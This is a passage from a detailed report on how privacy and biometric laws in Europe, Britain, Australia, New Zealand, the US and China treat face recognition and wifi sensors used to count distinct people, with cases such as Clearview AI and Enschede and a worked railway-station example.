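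In 2015 the advertising company JCDecaux wanted to test wifi sensors on its panels at La Défense, a business district near Paris. For four weeks, the sensors would have counted phones and measured how often they returned and what routes they took. JCDecaux planned to shorten the phones' wifi addresses and hash them with a secret salt, and argued that this made the data anonymous. The French data protection authority, CNIL, refused permission, and France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the refusal in 2017. The court reasoned that the test's aim of following people's movements and detecting repeat visits was incompatible with making the data anonymous.

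The Dutch city of Enschede used wifi sensors from 2017 to measure how busy its centre was. Security Management's *Enschede krijgt boete voor wifi tracking binnenstadpubliek* reports that the system registered each phone under a unique code. The Dutch regulator objected that counting had turned into following people, because the records made it possible to track shoppers and people who lived or worked in the centre.

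The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2021) imposed a €600,000 fine on the city for processing phone users' personal data without a legal basis. It was the authority's first GDPR fine against a government body, according to Out-Law's *Wi-Fi tracking fine highlights pseudonymisation risks*. Lawyers quoted there saw the fine as a warning about data that replaces names with codes but could still be used to identify people.

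The city challenged the fine, and in 2024 the Overijssel district court decided that the regulator had been wrong to impose it, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. The sensor supplier welcomed the ruling as recognition that its product met strict privacy standards. *Het begrip «persoonsgegevens» en het belang van Enschede* (Zwenne, 2024) uses the case to discuss what counts as personal data and how counting passers-by differs from wifi tracking.

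| System | What it was for | Regulator's decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDecaux, La Défense | Counting phones, repeat visits and routes | Refused permission in 2015 | Council of State upheld the refusal in 2017 |
| Cadillac Fairview, 19 malls | Counting visitors, repeat visits and rough routes | Not personal information, 2020 | The commissioners closed this part of the complaint |
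| Enschede city centre | Measuring how busy the centre was | €600,000 fine in 2021 | District court ruled against the fine in 2024 |

Technical details explain some of the difference. The Canadian contractor had replaced its hashes with random identifiers and knew only rough locations, which the commissioners considered too imprecise to reveal where someone lived or worked. But the Canadian system also detected repeat visits, so the French court's reasoning would probably have counted against it too. An operator can't assume that a method accepted in one country is lawful in another, even within the EU.

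The Enschede ruling is also a weak precedent for faces, because a photograph of someone is usually much easier to find than the address of their phone.

### Illinois, Texas and face grouping in photo collections

Companies have paid much more over photo libraries than over shop cameras. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of "face geometry", among other things, but not photographs. Before a company collects such a scan, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written consent. People can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one.

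Facebook used face templates to suggest whom users might want to tag in photographs. It paid $650 million to settle a class action by Illinois users, and a federal judge approved the settlement in 2021. Google Photos clusters faces in the same way as software that counts the people in an archive. In 2022, Google agreed to pay $100 million to Illinois residents who appeared in photographs on the service. Both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so neither settlement established whether grouping faces without naming them counts as identification.

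A federal appeals court came closer to that question in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024). Clayton Zellmer didn't use Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software computed a temporary "face signature" for every face in a photo and compared it with the stored templates of users who had turned on the tagging feature. The court ruled that the law covers only data that can identify a person. On the evidence, these signatures couldn't identify someone who wasn't a user, and they existed for only a fraction of a second.

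Counting distinct people is different because the system has to keep each person's template. A company could still cite *Zellmer* and argue that no name is attached to the template. That argument would be weak if the templates were in a searchable database, but Illinois courts can interpret their state's law differently from a federal court.

Illinois reduced the potential damages in August 2024. The state's supreme court had ruled the year before, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a company could commit a separate violation each time it scanned the same person. Under the amended law, a person can recover damages only once for repeated collection by the same method. If a shop negligently scanned a customer on 50 visits, the customer could have claimed up to $50,000 under the earlier interpretation, though judges could award less. The amended law allows $1,000. A shop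 with 10,000 such customers could still owe $10 million.

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over Facebook's photo tagging. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, but that settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so the amount for face grouping alone is unclear.

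### Newer rules for shops in Australia and New Zealand

After the 7-Eleven ruling, Australia's regulator told retailers to consider whether they could achieve their goals less intrusively. The OAIC (2022) cited a 2020 survey in which 52% of Australians were uncomfortable with shops collecting their biometric information and 25% were comfortable.

The next major cases concerned watchlists. The hardware chain Bunnings compared the face of everyone who entered certain shops with a list of people it considered a risk. If someone didn't match, it deleted their template within milliseconds. In 2024 the privacy commissioner, by then Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information even when it held a template this briefly, and that it had broken the law. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed her decision. It accepted that Bunnings could scan customers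 without consent to deal with serious crime and violence in its shops, but agreed that the company had failed to inform them properly.

Kind also ruled against the discount chain Kmart in September 2025. Kmart had scanned customers' faces in 28 shops to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. She found this disproportionate because the system was of limited use against fraud and captured the face of everyone who entered, the great majority of whom were not suspected of anything.

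The exception that helped Bunnings covers unlawful activity and serious misconduct. A shop that only wants to know how many customers return has no comparable exception, so 7-Eleven remains the more relevant case on counting people.

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code came into force in November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. Organisations must show that the processing is effective and proportionate, and that they couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose with less risk to privacy. The code covers software that sorts people into categories as well as software that recognises them. Estimating shoppers' characteristics may therefore be regulated there, even though it falls outside Article 9 in Europe.

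### Where the laws agree and differ

| Place | Is recognising an unnamed visitor enough? | What a shop would usually need for a face-based distinct count |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, according to the regulators' guidelines | Explicit consent from everyone scanned |
| Canada | Yes, according to the commissioners, but the British Columbia courts found no proof in one case | Express opt-in consent |
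| Australia | Yes, under the 7-Eleven ruling | Consent, and proof that the collection is reasonably necessary |
| Illinois | Probably, if the template could identify the person | Written notice and written consent |
| Texas | Probably, since the law covers records of face geometry | Notice and consent |

Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia agree that an operator can't avoid the law by not recording names or by deleting photographs quickly. They also agree that a general privacy policy or a vague sign at the door doesn't establish consent to face recognition. An operator also remains responsible when it hires a contractor, as Cadillac Fairview and 7-Eleven both found.

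Jurisdictions differ over what makes the data biometric identification. The European test depends on the operator's purpose, so software that only estimates age may escape Article 9. The Canadian commissioners put more weight on what someone could do with the stored data, and ruled against a company that hadn't tried to recognise returning visitors. In Australia, it was enough that the software distinguished one customer from the others.

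Enforcement also varies. An Illinois resident can sue for a fixed sum without showing harm. The Canadian shoppers lost partly because they couldn't show harm. Cadillac Fairview paid no penalty for collecting five million templates, and 7-Eleven's main punishment was an order to delete its templates. A company that considers only the likely cost might therefore worry more about a few thousand customers in Illinois than about millions elsewhere.

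## Rules on face recognition in public places and on scraped photos

Some jurisdictions have rules specifically for face recognition, in addition to data protection law. These rules depend mainly on who is using it, where the camera points and where the photos came from. Legislators wrote most of them with police cameras and photo-scraping companies in mind, so the strictest ones often don't apply to a shop that counts its visitors.

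### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, three of which concern faces, and imposes duties on a longer list of uses it classes as high-risk.

- Nobody may use AI to create or expand a face recognition database through "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or security camera footage.
- Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by their supposed race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of images is exempt, including by police.
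- Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except for three purposes.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the bans. It compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible, whereas collecting pictures of one particular suspect is targeted. The scraping ban can apply even if the database is temporary or face recognition isn't its main purpose, as long as someone could use it for face recognition.

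Counting distinct people is closer to the scraping ban than an operator might expect. If a shop extracts every face from its camera footage and keeps the templates for a month, it has a temporary, untargeted database that can be used for recognition. The shop's best defence is that "scraping" normally means harvesting existing images, whereas a camera installed to count people captures its own. This seems the better reading for a live counter, but it is less convincing for a company that runs last year's security recordings through face software to count its distinct customers.

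The ban on categorisation doesn't cover age or sex, so it would not have stopped the Canadian mall directories from estimating them. But it would stop a shop from counting how many visitors appear to belong to a particular ethnic group if the software classified each visitor individually.

Police may use real-time identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The crime must be on a list in the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Several conditions also apply:

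1. The country must have passed a law that allows such use. Countries can also refuse to allow it at all.
2. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.
3. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data.
4. The police may only look for specific individuals.

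London's deployments would be hard to run under these EU rules. Their watchlists hold well over 10,000 people, and about a fifth of the Croydon arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions, which is not on the EU's list of serious crimes.

The AI Act's ban on real-time identification does not cover searches of recorded footage, so it matters what counts as "real-time". The Act counts identification after a short delay as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted Pride events and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended banned ones. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act. Part of the dispute was whether checking photographs soon after police take them is real-time identification or a retrospective search.

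### Whether an unnamed count is "remote biometric identification"

The AI Act defines a remote biometric identification system as AI that identifies people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with those in a reference database. Counting distinct people by their faces meets most of this definition, because visitors only walk past and the templates of earlier visitors serve as the reference database.

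It is unclear whether recognising a returning visitor only as number 20,417 counts as identification under the AI Act. The Act describes biometric identification as recognising people to establish their identity, which most readers would take to mean finding out who they are. But European regulators read the GDPR as treating the detection of a returning person as identification, and a court could apply the same reasoning to the AI Act. The narrower reading fits the AI Act's wording slightly better, though a supplier would be unwise to rely on it.

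Whether a shop's customer count is remote identification affects only how much work the shop must do to comply. The ban doesn't apply to a shop counting its customers, because it covers only law enforcement, including work that a company does on behalf of the police. If the count is remote identification, it is a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping, accuracy testing and human oversight.

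Whether recognising unnamed faces counts as identification matters far more if police want to count the different people who attended a week of protests. If it does, counting them live for law enforcement would be illegal, because counting isn't one of the three permitted purposes. Otherwise the ban wouldn't apply, although the police would still need a basis in data protection law.

### Which EU duties apply now

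The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

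| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| The three bans on face recognition practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking a ban, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that a system is categorising them biometrically | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

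*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics among the fields with the new 2027 deadline. The delay also affects police, since Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high risk systems including biometrics* includes law enforcement among the high-risk uses. One postponed rule requires police to get approval within 48 hours when they search recordings for a particular suspect.

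The amendments left the bans on face recognition in place and added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions that they also broadened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, which could help make counts fairer. A supplier needs some information about visitors' ethnicity to measure whether its software merges visitors from one ethnic group more often than others.

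### How British courts have judged police use

Britain has no law specifically on face recognition. Police use it under their general powers, within limits set by human rights, data protection and equality law. Courts have ruled twice on whether those limits are clear enough.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, brought the first case. South Wales Police had probably scanned his face on a shopping street and at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, finding that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges also found that the force had not properly assessed the privacy risks or done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. They did not rule that live face recognition was unlawful in principle.

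The courts did not return to police use of face recognition for more than five years, as the legal blog Panopticon noted in *AI and Policing*. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers held Thompson for over 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court.

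The challenge led to some changes before it reached a judge. Big Brother Watch reports that the force accepted that parts of its old policy were not "clearly expressed" and adopted a new one in September 2024. The new policy removed broad watchlist categories that had let officers include victims and associates of wanted people.

The judges considered only this new policy, and on 21 April 2026 they dismissed the claim. The court's own summary, the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), explains that the policy allows live recognition in three situations:

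- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and important infrastructure
- where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present

The claimants argued that these categories covered so much of London that officers could use the cameras almost anywhere they liked. The judges replied that a policy may leave room for judgement as long as clear rules prevent arbitrary decisions. The force identifies hotspots from crime data, intelligence and its collective experience, not from an officer's hunch or the number of people who walk past. Before each deployment, it must also consider whether the cameras might deter lawful protest.

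The ruling is narrow. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under equality law. The court also excluded their expert evidence on how much of the city the policy covered and how well the cameras worked, because it considered neither relevant to whether the rules were clear. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including whether a few hundred arrests justify scanning a million faces.

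It is also a poor precedent for counting distinct people, because the police immediately delete the data of anyone who doesn't match, and a system that counts distinct people can't do that.

Thompson said he would seek to appeal. The police had separately paid him a settlement for his own treatment.

### What the British government has promised

UK ministers say the existing law is sufficient but too scattered. They consulted on a new framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Five months after the consultation closed, a House of Lords committee asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why she still had no policy. Its chair, Lord Foster, also asked why she had allowed police to move from mobile to fixed cameras in the meantime, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. Mahmood answered that the current use had a legal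 basis, but that only around 18 of the 43 police forces used live recognition and wider use needed a more robust framework.

The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a law setting out powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and a new independent body to take over the work of several existing ones. According to a separate Home Office announcement, police would be allowed to use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race.

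None of this is law yet. A minister told Parliament in May that the government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). On 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to introduce the bill in Parliament.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human rights, data protection and equality law | Law |
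| The Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 | Upheld by a court, but the force can rewrite it |
| Restriction to places where wanted people may be | Proposed |
| Independent oversight body that can seek an injunction | Proposed |
| Code of practice for police | Proposed |
| Code of practice for businesses that use face recognition against crime | Proposed |

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but lists many gaps in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asks how officials will judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, who will decide whether a technology works, whether the new body will have enough money and staff, and how the rules for businesses will be enforced. These are good questions for any proposed watchdog, because a power to seek injunctions is of little use without inspectors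 who can find out what the police are doing.

The framework may not cover counting people. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), it would apply to public bodies in England and Wales that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, and the private code is for businesses that use biometrics to prevent or detect crime. A council that counts visitors to a high street or a shop that counts its customers is not using biometrics for any of these purposes. Unless the bill is broader than the plans, data protection law will remain the main limit on both kinds of counting.

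The plans don't cover Scotland either. Its biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, was calling for legislation there in September (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*). At Westminster, the Home Affairs Committee announced on 25 November that MPs would examine whether police technology, including live face recognition, delivers the benefits that forces expect (*New inquiry*, 2026).

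### City and state limits in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a moratorium on federal use, but Congress has not passed one. Most limits on government use therefore come from cities and states, and they vary widely.

In 2019, San Francisco became the first large city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, and Boston and other cities followed. Maine prohibits most government use but lets police request a search in a serious case if they have probable cause. Montana bans continuous face surveillance by the government and generally requires a warrant for a search. Since October 2024, Maryland has limited police searches to a list of serious crimes and prohibited officers from arresting someone based on a match alone.

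Other governments have relaxed their limits. In 2021, Virginia banned local police from using face recognition without specific approval. A year later, it allowed them to use software that scored at least 98% in NIST's tests. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and began allowing searches for suspects in violent crimes in 2022. Federal immigration agents, who aren't bound by city bans, started using a face recognition app in the street in 2025.

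These limits mostly concern government use, so they don't affect shops, but since January 2021 Portland, Oregon, has also banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Its ordinance describes the technology as searching for a face in a collection of stored images, which a system that counts distinct people does for each visitor. By contrast, a shop in New York City may collect customers' biometric data if it puts up a clear sign at the entrance, but it may not sell the data.

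### China's 2025 measures

China introduced national rules on face recognition on 1 June 2025. They were issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules build on a 2021 privacy law and require operators to have a specific purpose and a real need, cause as little harm as possible, and assess the risks beforehand. Operators can't make face recognition the only way for people to prove who they are if another method would serve the same purpose. Face data should normally stay on the device that captured them, and operators may keep them only as long as necessary.

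In public places, an operator may install face recognition equipment only if public security requires it, and must put up clear signs. It may not install the equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. Under the privacy law, the operator may use the data it collects for another purpose only with each person's separate consent. A shop that wants to count its customers by their faces would therefore need to ask them, much as it would in Europe.

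The measures have broad exceptions. They don't apply to research or to training algorithms, and the condition that equipment serve public security does little to restrain the police, who largely decide what public security requires. The measures protect people much better against shops, landlords and apps than against the state, and would not have prevented the monitoring of Uyghurs described earlier.

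One provision requires an operator that stores the faces of 100,000 people to register with the authorities within 30 working days. An operator with 300,000 unnamed templates can't tell whether it has reached that number without working out how many different people they belong to.

In March 2021, before the measures existed, the annual consumer rights programme of China's state broadcaster reported that cameras in shops of the bathroom brand Kohler and other companies captured customers' faces without consent and could recognise returning customers. Kohler replied that it had used the cameras only to count visitors and was removing them.

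The table compares the four approaches. The last column assumes a private shop that wants to count its distinct visitors by face.

| Place | Mainly forbidden | Mainly permitted | Who supervises | A shop's distinct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Untargeted scraping, sensitive categorisation, most live police use | Narrow live searches with approval, and retrospective searches | Courts, data protection and market regulators | Not clearly banned, but needs consent under the GDPR |
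| Britain | Arbitrary police use | Live police use under a clear policy | Courts and regulators, with a new body proposed | Depends on data protection law |
| United States | Depends on the city or state | Most federal and much local police use | Courts, city councils and consumer protection agencies | Banned in Portland, subject to consent or notice in some places |
| China | Unnecessary or forced use by companies | Use for public security | The internet regulator and the police | Needs separate consent |

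### What Clearview AI built

Clearview AI, founded in New York in 2017, copies pictures that contain faces from public web pages, computes a template of each face and stores it in an archive with the address of the page. A customer uploads a photograph of an unknown person and gets back similar faces with links to where they appeared. The links often lead to a name. Most customers are police forces and other government agencies.

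The public first learned how widely police used Clearview in January 2020, when Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that the company had over three billion images and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. By 2025 Clearview was advertising more than 50 billion images, or about six for every person alive, though some people may have thousands and many have none.

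Privacy regulators have generally rejected Clearview's argument that it collects only what anyone can see on the public internet, because people who post a holiday picture don't expect a company to turn it into a searchable template. In *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, Privacy International reports that it and other groups filed complaints in five jurisdictions in 2021, and that regulators in all five found the company's conduct illegal.

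| Regulator | Main orders | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, three provinces, 2021 | Stop collecting and delete | None |
| Australia, 2021 | Stop collecting and delete | None |
| Italy, 2022 | Stop and delete | €20 million |
| Britain, 2022 | Stop and delete | £7,552,800 |
| Greece, 2022 | Stop and delete | €20 million |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | Stop and delete | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
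| Netherlands, 2024 | Stop | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continuing |

EU regulators have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, not counting the possible extra Dutch penalty. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintained that EU law didn't apply to it. There is little public evidence that it has paid any of these fines or deleted many European faces. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, because managers can be arrested if they travel to Europe.

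Deleting the data of one country's residents is also hard, because a photograph doesn't show where the person in it lives. Clearview told a Canadian court that it couldn't reliably tell which faces belonged to people in British Columbia, but the court upheld the province's order in December 2024. This difficulty is a weak excuse for a company that collects faces indiscriminately, but an honest attempt to obey such an order might require deleting far more than one country's data.

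American lawsuits have had more effect on whom Clearview can sell to. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued the company under Illinois' biometric law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to give most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its archive, and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. Illinois residents can ask to be left out of search results, but they have to send Clearview a photograph so that it can recognise them.

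A second settlement, approved in March 2025, covers a nationwide class action by people whose faces are in Clearview's archive. Clearview didn't have enough money for a large payment, so the class received a claim to 23% of the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. People will get money mainly if investors buy the company or its shares, which gives them a financial interest in its success. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the deal didn't stop Clearview from collecting faces.

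### Does searching for a face monitor behaviour?

The British fine raises the question of what counts as monitoring, which could also affect foreign suppliers of counting systems. The GDPR applies to a company outside Europe if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there, and Britain's version does the same for people in Britain. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and has told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

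In October 2023 a first tribunal ruled for Clearview. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025), whose members represent both sides, the tribunal considered the company's activities to be within the geographical reach of the GDPR but outside the kinds of activity it covers, because the customers were foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal, a higher court, overturned this in October 2025 on three of the regulator's four grounds. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* summarises the tribunal's reasoning on monitoring. Clearview organises its data so that customers can identify and analyse people later, and the judges regarded this as monitoring in itself. They also noted that Clearview's pictures are "behaviourally rich" because they show people drinking, smoking, holding money or attending a sports event.

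The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the arguments as Privacy International, which supports the regulator, described them. They lead to a decision in up to three steps:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour? If so, its appeal fails.
2. If not, does its work relate to monitoring by its customers? If it doesn't, the law doesn't reach the company.
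3. If it does, is Clearview exempt because those customers are foreign states?

On the third point, Privacy International argues that only states can claim the legal protection given to states. Its programme director, Tom West, warns in *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that agencies could otherwise outsource intrusive work to private companies outside the law. This argument seems strong because Clearview itself decides to collect the pictures, before any police force asks for a search.

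Even if the courts ruled for the regulator, the first tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law. The Upper Tribunal had sent the case back to it for that decision, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *London calling*. More than four years after the fine, the courts were still considering whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

The Upper Tribunal's view of monitoring would also cover many face databases built for counting. Suppose an American supplier stores templates of shoppers in Leeds, with the time of each visit, so that its software can recognise them next week. Its records show less of what people were doing than Clearview's photographs do, but they are organised to recognise the same person later, and a series of visits is itself behaviour. Data protection law would cover the British shop in any case, and would probably cover the supplier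 too if the Upper Tribunal's reasoning survives.

### Which rules have stopped a system

Regulators have had most success against companies with business or assets in their own territory. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which had no face recognition law to rely on, used a general ban on unfair business practices to act against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had compared customers in hundreds of shops with a list of suspected thieves. Over five days, its software matched a single listed face more than 900 times in over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. The company agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the photographs and any algorithms made from them.

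Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021 and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited growing concerns and unclear rules, and it had just settled the Illinois class action. The risk of paying damages for each person probably influenced the company more than an order to write a better policy would have.

Rules restricting police use of face recognition have more often changed a system than ended it. South Wales Police suspended live recognition after losing to Bridges but started again in 2022 with revised policies. The Metropolitan Police narrowed its watchlists when Thompson and Carlo sued, then won the case and expanded its use of cameras. Much of what the courts require is documentation, such as a clear policy, a risk assessment and a record of who approved each deployment. Changing these documents can protect people, as when the Metropolitan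 Police removed victims and associates from its watchlists, but a force that meets the requirements can still scan as many faces as before.

Bans on government use are simpler, but police have found ways around them. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras, although the city allowed only searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. In all three cities, journalists, not an official inspector, revealed what officers were doing. A council that adopts a ban should also decide who will check how the police identified their suspects.

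## Deciding whether a count is necessary and how to make it less intrusive

Many of these laws require an operator to show that it needs biometric data before collecting any. Anyone judging a proposed system can apply this necessity test without first deciding what counts as identification.

### Testing whether a count is necessary

Regulators word the test differently but want much the same evidence. Britain's ICO, in *Data protection requirements when using biometric data*, tells organisations to consider at the planning stage whether biometric data would meet their needs in a targeted and effective way, and whether a less intrusive alternative could reasonably meet them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Guidance for processing biometrics* (2025) divides the assessment into legitimate need, effectiveness, minimal intrusiveness and proportionality.

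An assessor can start with the decision that the count will inform. *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* (2025), a guide from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, rejects purposes as broad as "for business use" and doesn't allow organisations to collect biometric data in case it becomes useful later. An operator should be able to name a decision and the figure that would change it. A station manager who would do the same thing with 200,000 visitors as with 300,000 doesn't need a count to distinguish between them.

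The operator next has to decide whether a cruder number would do. Ticket office hours depend on entries per hour, and platform safety depends on a head count. According to the New Zealand guide, an alternative doesn't have to achieve exactly the same outcome as the biometric system. Otherwise, an operator could rule out everything except face recognition by defining its purpose as "an exact count of different faces". The guide also says that convenience alone doesn't make a biometric system necessary.

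If a distinct count is necessary, the assessor needs to know what data the system stores, for how long, and who could misuse it, including the operator's staff, the supplier, a thief, and anyone who might later buy the company or demand the data.

Proportionality means weighing the benefit against the intrusion. The Canadian guidance compares a biometric system with a non-biometric alternative, so only the extra benefit counts. If a survey would estimate the number of visitors to within 10%, the operator can count only the added accuracy as a benefit of face recognition. The guidance adds that safeguards can't make an inappropriate collection appropriate, so encrypting an unnecessary database doesn't justify it.

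The necessity test can be hard to pass. In 2021 Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, wrote that users of live facial recognition must "demonstrate that less intrusive techniques won't work". Computer Weekly reported that her office had carried out six investigations, and that all the organisations had stopped using the technology or decided not to start.

### The impact assessment

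The GDPR requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, lists the assessment's four minimum elements: a description of what will happen to the data, an assessment of necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks to people, and the planned safeguards. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator then has eight weeks to give advice, or 14 in complex cases.

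The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft form for public consultation, lists the situations in which the law requires a DPIA. A station that kept face templates for a month would probably fall under two of them, large-scale use of biometric data and large-scale systematic monitoring of a public area. On the form, the operator has to state why it needs each item of data, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them, with reasons.

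The accompanying guide, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), separates risks that exist even when the system works as designed from those that arise when something goes wrong. An assessment that covers only hacking would therefore be incomplete, because authorised staff can follow a visitor whose assigned number stays the same for a month. Operators may describe a safeguard as "implemented" only if it works in the live system and they have evidence that it does. The assessment ends with a decision to proceed, proceed on stated conditions, consult the regulator, or abandon the plan.

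The main weakness of a DPIA is that operators assess themselves. Rijo gives the example of FC Barcelona, which rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine. The Spanish regulator also fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002 over face recognition for passengers, because its DPIA didn't show that the system was necessary and proportionate. The regulator suspended the system until Aena produced a proper assessment, according to the law firm CMS. TodoAlicante's *Aena to Appeal €10 Million Fine Imposed by AEPD* (2025) reports Aena's reply that there had been no security breach and that the fine was disproportionate. But the fine was for failing to justify the system, and an operator can fail to do that even if no data leak.

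A reader short of time should start with the pages on alternatives. If those pages compare only face recognition products, the operator hasn't tested whether it needs face recognition.

### A station with 30,000 visits a day

Suppose a railway station has 30,000 visits (entries through its doors) a day, or 900,000 in a 30-day month. The managers want to know how many different people come in a month, because advertisers will pay a higher rate if there are more than 150,000. Setting that rate is one of the few decisions that depend on a distinct count.

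Suppose also that 5,000 of each day's visits are second visits by people who already came that day, so 25,000 different people come each day, and that 270,000 different people come over the month. The table compares four designs, assuming they make no errors.

| Design | What it reports | What it stores | Who could check whether Ana came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line counter | 900,000 entries | Positions of people in view | Nobody, once she has passed |
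| Short-term matching on one camera | Also about 900,000, with fewer double counts of people who linger | Templates for a few seconds | Almost nobody |
| Templates kept for a day | 25,000 people a day | Up to 25,000 people's templates | Anyone with the database, the software and her photograph, until the end of the day |
| Templates kept for a month | 270,000 people | Up to 270,000 people's templates | The same people, for up to a month |

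Short-term matching adds little here. It can correct for a person who steps behind a pillar in the doorway, but it counts Ana again every time she comes to the station. It can also be inaccurate in crowds, as the Wuhan metro tests showed.

Keeping templates for a day is a poor compromise, because it creates a searchable database but still doesn't tell the managers how many distinct people there were over the 30 days. The 30 daily totals add up to 750,000, almost three times the true number.

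Only the month-long database measures the right thing, but it would also make errors. Suppose the software falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million. Once it holds 200,000 templates, a newcomer has about an 18% chance of matching one of them. Over the month, the software would miss about 31,000 people by mistaking them for earlier visitors. If it also failed to recognise 2% of the 630,000 return visits, it would add about 12,600 duplicates, bringing the final count to around 250,000. With a false match rate of one in 10 million, it would miss only about 3,600 people, but the station would have to show that its own cameras achieved that rate.

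### An estimate without biometrics

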